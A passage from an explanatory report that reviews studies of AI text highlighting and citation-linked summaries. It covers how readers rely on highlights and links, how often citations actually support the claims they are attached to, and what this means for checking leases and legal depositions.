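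Twelve of the 18 readers said they liked being able to skip words and still get the gist. One described the grey text as "additional filler". Others read the dark words first and went back to the grey ones when a question required it. Gu and colleagues relied on the readers' own accounts and did not track their eyes, but the accounts suggest that many people treat unmarked text as optional. The exam questions also gave the readers a reason to go back to the grey text, which a tenant who thinks the lease bans subletting does not have.

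One participant complained that the program sometimes greyed out transition words, which made it harder to follow the logic. In a contract, a reader who skips similar words, such as "unless" and "except", can get the rule backwards. Gu and colleagues did not test legal documents.

### What poor highlights do to readers

Good highlights save time more reliably than they improve understanding, and bad ones can make readers less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019) reports on experiments in which 1,337 paid online workers answered simple questions about texts. Some workers judged whether a research abstract involved older adults or technology for social contact, and others judged whether a product review was about a book. The researchers varied the share of texts with useful highlights from none to all, and gave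 one group no highlights.

Even workers whose texts all had useful highlights were not significantly more accurate than workers without highlights. In a more demanding version with longer pages, highlights cut the median time per decision from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds, while median accuracy stayed at 67%.

On the product reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on a third of the texts were the least accurate. They did significantly worse than workers without highlights, and worse than workers whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues found a similar pattern in decision times and suggest that people who see only useless highlights learn to ignore them. Highlights that are only occasionally useful may therefore do more harm than useless ones, because readers keep relying on them.

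The drop was largest where the highlight pointed to the wrong answer. For the question about technology, the workers' combined answers had an F1 of 0.72 without highlights. In the group where a third of the texts had useful highlights, F1 was 0.18 on the texts with misleading highlights. The gap is large enough to take seriously, although some of those texts may have been harder than average.

Studies of reading comprehension also give mixed results. Mason, Ronconi and colleagues (2024) gave 170 university students a text to study on a screen (*Highlighting and highlighted information in text comprehension and learning from digital reading*). Students given a highlighted version did no better overall than those given a plain one. Highlights did improve literal comprehension among students who were better at resisting quick, intuitive answers. Mason and colleagues also describe a 2022 review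 in which ready-made highlights improved memory and comprehension, but participants in all but one of its studies read on paper.

The effect of irrelevant highlights also seems to depend on the reader. In *Do highlights affect comprehension?*, Dodson, Freund and Kopak grouped readers by cognitive style and found that irrelevant highlights significantly lowered comprehension in one group.

None of these experiments used contracts, and lawyers may read more carefully than students or paid online workers. But lawyers use highlights to save time, and the experiments suggest that faster reading does not guarantee accuracy.

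### Do readers trust the marks too much?

Highlights can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models answered questions and marked the facts they used, both in the question and in the answer. People with limited time then judged whether the answers were correct. Highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and made people better at recognizing correct answers, but also made them more likely to accept wrong ones.

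A model wrote the text in this test, so the test doesn't directly show what happens when a program only marks a source. Still, the marks in the question may have reassured people that the model had considered the right facts. A lawyer who sees a neatly highlighted contract could similarly assume that the program had found every relevant clause.

The absence of a highlight can mislead too. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights faulty arguments in online text. One participant pointed out that people might assume the unmarked text was fine. In response, the researchers proposed hiding the highlights at first and showing them after a delay. A reader of a contract could likewise assume that an unmarked page is safe.

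In preliminary studies for *Scim* (2022), a tool that highlights research papers, some readers doubted that an AI could choose the right passages and said they might trust other people's highlights more. Such doubts protect readers from bad highlights, but a reader who distrusts every highlight has to read the whole document and saves no time. We can't tell from these remarks how common trust or distrust is.

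### When can a reader recover from a bad selection?

Defenders of highlighting can reply that its errors are easier to recover from than those of a written summary. Gu and colleagues call a tool "AI-resilient" if readers can notice its choices, judge them and recover from the bad ones. A reader has to go back to the source to find errors in a written summary, but someone reading highlights is already reading the source. Gu and colleagues count the complaint about grey transition words as a success because the participant could see what the program had done and disagree with it.

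The reply is convincing when the missing words are near the highlight and the reader reads them and understands their importance. A lawyer reviewing the sublet clause would probably see "without" right after the marked ban and read on, but a tenant skimming 40 pages on a phone might miss it.

Suppose 100 highlights each leave out an important condition. In 80 cases the condition is in the same sentence or the next one, and in 20 it is on a distant page. A reader who checks the text around three-quarters of the highlights will find 60 of the conditions and miss 40. Checking around every highlight would still miss the 20 on distant pages.

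A reader can also recover from a bad paraphrase by checking it against the source, so the advantage of highlighting is that it makes checking easier. A reader can glance at the end of a highlighted sentence, while someone checking a summary first has to find the right passage. This advantage shrinks if the summary links each statement to its passage. It may disappear if an exception appears far from the highlighted text, because both readers then have to search the document.

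### What highlighting cannot do

A program can't highlight the answer to some questions because no single passage contains it. A landlord with 200 leases may want to know how many allow subletting with consent. A program can mark the clause in each lease, but someone still has to read the 200 clauses and count. The same problem arises when an answer depends on facts from different documents. If a deadline in a lease runs from receipt of a notice, and only a postal record shows when the notice arrived, the deadline appears in neither document.

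Highlighting also can't show that something is missing. If a lease has no clause allowing the tenant to leave early, there is nothing to mark, and the pages look the same as they would if the program had overlooked the clause. A separate message could report that the program found no such clause, but this would be a new statement about the lease that could be wrong.

Readers who can't understand the original wording, such as a tenant who reads only Spanish and has an English lease, need a translation or an explanation. Both involve rewriting, which risks changing the meaning, but the exact words alone are of little use to these readers.

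## Can a written summary be linked to its source closely enough to be checked?

A summary can link each statement to a passage in the source, which makes many errors quicker to find. But the linked passage may not support the statement, and links can't lead a reader to anything the summary leaves out.

### From quotation to free rewriting

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) classifies text with citations by how far it may depart from the passages it cites. The table applies the paper's definitions to the sublet clause.

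| Kind of text | What it may change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Nothing inside the quotation marks | The tenant "may not sublet the premises without the Landlord's prior written consent, which shall not be unreasonably withheld". |
| Paraphrased | The wording, but not the information | The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's prior written consent, which the landlord may not unreasonably withhold. |
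| Entailed | It may also leave information out | The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's prior written consent. |
| Abstractive | It may also add claims without a citation | The tenant may sublet only with the landlord's prior written consent, which usually takes two weeks. |

Exact matching can verify the quoted version. The entailed version meets its standard despite leaving out the landlord's duty to be reasonable.

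Worledge and colleagues had 31 people check cited answers from seven systems to 480 questions. Checking a sentence took over 40% longer when it paraphrased the source instead of quoting it, because the checkers also had to compare the wording. People generally found the freer text more useful, so companies have a reason to offer text that is harder to check.

### Citations added after writing

In the simplest design, a model writes the text, and a second program then looks for passages that match each sentence. The passages did not influence the writing, so some sentences may have no good match.

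One system that Worledge and colleagues tested had GPT-4 answer without sources, then used a Google tool to search for supporting ones. The citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences. For Google's Gemini app, which also added some of its citations afterwards, the figure was 15.0%. Both systems date from 2024, and a summarizer should do better because it has the document when it writes.

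*Where did you get that?* (2025) tested this kind of matching on human-written news summaries. One summary says that people in Arab countries consider the soles of shoes the ultimate insult. The best match in the articles supports this, but lower-ranked matches say the worst insult is throwing a shoe at someone or hitting them with one. Offering three matches instead of one seemed to improve support overall, but a reader who opened the wrong match might doubt a correct sentence.

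### Selecting passages first

A program can instead choose the passages before it writes, so that the same passages guide the writing and serve as citations.

Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Text Reduction*, trained a network to write a text that contained everything in a document's highlighted passages and nothing else. Giving the network the whole document, rather than only the highlights, raised people's rating of its fluency from 3.12 to 4.58 out of 5.

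But the network also took facts from the surrounding text. In a check of ten documents, the source supported 85.1% of the facts in its summaries, compared with 80.9% for a network trained without highlights. The highlights alone supported 52.5% of the facts in the summaries, and the summaries included 45.7% of the highlighted facts. If the network had cited the highlights, the citations would have been wrong or incomplete for almost half of what it wrote. A third of the faithfulness errors came from wrongly combining separate highlights.

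Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into smaller steps:

1. A language model copies out the relevant passages. A program searches for each one in the source and drops any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, each with enough material for one sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. It writes one sentence from each group, taking account of the sentences before it. The group becomes the sentence's citation.

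People evaluated a version in which the model did the last two steps together. The tasks were summarizing several news articles and answering questions from supplied documents. The table compares this version with a method that cites whole documents.

| | Summaries: whole documents cited | Summaries: selected passages cited | Answers: whole documents cited | Answers: selected passages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
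| Sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Average checking time | 47 seconds | 22 seconds | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |

Citing selected passages cut the time needed to check summaries by about half. The citations supported these summaries less well, but that doesn't prove the summaries contained more false statements, because a short passage supports less than the whole article. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited passage or the next one. A link should therefore show the passage within the source, as a highlight does, rather than on its own.

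### Exact quotations joined by new text

*SEMQA* (2023) proposes answers that mix quoted passages with connecting text. If every factual statement is a quotation, the reader mainly has to check that none is out of context. But when a language model generates the quotations itself, it can invent them. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models given only an instruction to put quotations in brackets. Between 37% and 96% of the quotations appeared word for word in the source, depending on the model and the dataset.

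Their own method blocks any token that would depart from the source, as Štulc and Drchal's does, but only between an opening and a closing bracket. The model can start copying anywhere in the source and stop at any point, so it doesn't have to write out the whole document.

With this restriction, 98% to 100% of quotations were exact. The exceptions seem to have occurred when the model produced the bracket and the next letter as a single token, so the program didn't recognize the bracket. A final search for each quotation in the source would catch these cases.

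The restriction doesn't ensure that the model quotes the right passage. On questions about aviation and space, with irrelevant passages mixed in, one model's quotations exactly matched the expected answer in 26% of cases with the restriction and 30% without it. The restriction also doesn't apply to the text connecting the quotations. For example, the sentence "The lease lets the tenant 'sublet the premises' freely" contains an exact quotation but reverses the meaning of the clause.

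### Links from single phrases

A sentence often contains several facts, and a citation at the end doesn't show which passage supports which fact. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a program that links individual phrases to the source instead. It shows the summary and the source side by side, and when the reader points at a phrase in the summary, it highlights the matching passage in the source. In a summary of a medical record, "apart from an abnormal heart sound" is linked to a line of the doctor's shorthand. A patient can also point at the shorthand to see the plain wording.

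GPT-4 wrote the summaries, split them into claims and matched each claim to a passage in the source. Doctors who reviewed 159 links in ten records found 129 fully correct, 18 slightly inaccurate and 12 wrong. One slightly inaccurate link connected "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that doesn't always cause both.

Experts can correct the links before anyone uses them, but this took 10 to 25 minutes per record. A typical record had only about 300 words, which a doctor could read in a couple of minutes. Correcting the links makes more sense when many people will read the summary or when its readers can't understand the source.

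*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader select any phrase in a summary and ask for its source. A language model first rewrites the phrase so that it makes sense alone. For example, "They deserve to know what they are eating" becomes a statement about consumers. The model then looks for short source passages that support the rewritten statement. On news summaries written without citations, this reduced the text to read from about 1,680 words to 32, not counting common words such as "the".

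The passages were often too short to prove the statement. In the researchers' own check of 20 examples per set-up, the passages supported 39% of the facts in those summaries, while the full articles supported 91.5%. Across all four set-ups, the passages supported between 32% and 60% of the facts. They often left out the document's broader subject. For a summary of Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings, the program found the issues under discussion but not the words "Supreme Court". A reader can often find such context by looking around the passage, but this uses some of the time the short link saved.

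### Does the cited passage support the claim?

In the earlier example about an appeal deadline, the program cited a real rule on the right subject, but the rule didn't apply. A link to that rule would still have worked. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests whether language models can recognize legal claims that the cited decision doesn't support.

The test uses 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The claims imitate the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A language model wrote 849 supported claims, then altered them to produce false or unsupported ones. Of the 3,396 claims, a quarter are supported, half contradict the decision, and the decision neither supports nor contradicts the remaining quarter.

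Seven models read each decision in full and classified its claims. The table shows their average accuracy on the altered claims.

| Alteration | Relation to the decision | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A condition changed, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Contradicts it | 97% |
| The outcome reversed | Contradicts it | 96% |
| A name swapped for another in the decision | Contradicts it | 91% |
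| The majority's view attributed to a dissent, or the reverse | Contradicts it | 86% |
| A plausible detail added, such as a filing date | Not found in it | 81% |
| A claim about an argument that the court never discussed | Not found in it | 80% |
| A reference to an earlier case that the decision never mentions | Not found in it | 72% |

The models accepted 15.4% of the not-found claims as supported, but only 4.3% of the contradictory ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7% of the not-found claims, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%.

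Some of these mistakes came from using legal knowledge that was not in the source. One claim was that an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gives only the statute's number, and most of the models accepted the claim, apparently by drawing on outside information about what the statute covers. A lawyer might accept it too, but someone who followed the link would not find those words in the decision.

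Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But a simple majority vote would have been wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), because four or more models were wrong on each of them, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on about 3%. Gemini may have had an advantage, because it had also collected the real lawyers' notes used as examples for the claims. The claims are artificial, so the results show which errors are hard to detect, but not how often they occur in real summaries.

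### A tool for checking deposition summaries

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before a trial, and the transcript can run to hundreds of pages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for legal professionals who use machine summaries early in a case. The prototype helps them choose between two summaries or correct one.

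A language model first lists the key facts in the transcript, each with the page and line numbers of the testimony. It then compares the summary with this list and rates each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The missing and partly present facts appear as possible additions, and the user can click a citation to open the testimony. When the user compares two summaries, colours distinguish the facts in both from those in only one.

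The prototype also checks the summary's own citations. In one example, a sentence in the summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't mention life insurance, so the tool marks the citation as insufficient. The user still has to decide whether to change the sentence.

This design can reveal omissions because it starts from the transcript, but the list is also a machine summary. The tool can't flag a fact as missing if the model left it off the list. Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts averaging about 3,760 lines. They report no user study or accuracy test, so there is no evidence yet on how many omissions the tool finds or how many false warnings it gives.

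### Do links help people find errors?

The best evidence that links help readers check summaries comes from a small study by Kambhamettu and colleagues with 21 participants, one of whom did not finish. Participants used summaries to answer questions about medical records. The record was always visible beside the summary, but links between the two were available for only half of the questions. When the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% (5 of 40) to 70% (28 of 40) and cut the average time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. When experts had already corrected the summaries, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% with links, but the difference was not significant.

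The low score without links shows that putting the source next to the summary isn't enough, even when the source is short. Participants were about as confident without links as with them, even though most of their answers without links were wrong. But each question directed them to a point where the summary and the record disagreed. People reading a summary on their own have no such prompt, so they may not open the link that would reveal the error.

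A larger study suggests that most people don't open links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). This figure overstates how often they opened links, because pointing the mouse at a citation to see its web address also counted as checking.

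In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their direct comparison of randomly cited and uncited answers covers only cases in which participants had checked the citations, and it showed no significant difference. Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, so this doesn't show that checking exposed errors.

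Kambhamettu and colleagues gave people a reason to look for a particular fact, while Ding and colleagues let them ask whatever they liked, with little at stake. Lawyers might check more often than either group. Farzi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text behind summaries increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time, but neither result shows that the experts found more errors. Together, the studies suggest that links help people who are already checking something, but may only reassure those who aren't. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can also reassure people, by making an unsupported statement look as if it has a source.

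### What a reader can find by following every link

Suppose a lease summary says that the tenant may sublet "after giving the landlord written notice". A reader who follows the link to the sublet clause will see that the tenant needs the landlord's consent. Following links can reveal statements that contradict the cited passage, details that the passage doesn't contain, and links to the wrong place. As with highlights, a reader who also reads the surrounding text can find a missing condition nearby, but not an exception on a distant page.

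When a summary omits a clause, it has no phrase that could link to that clause. If a lease has 120 clauses and the summary links to 15 of them, a reader who follows every link has not seen the other 105.

Links from the source back to the summary help the reader a little to spot what the summary left out. In *Traceable Text*, holding down a key highlights every passage that the summary links to, so the reader can see which parts of the source the summary doesn't cover. But most of those parts are probably unimportant, and the reader has to read them to find any that matter.
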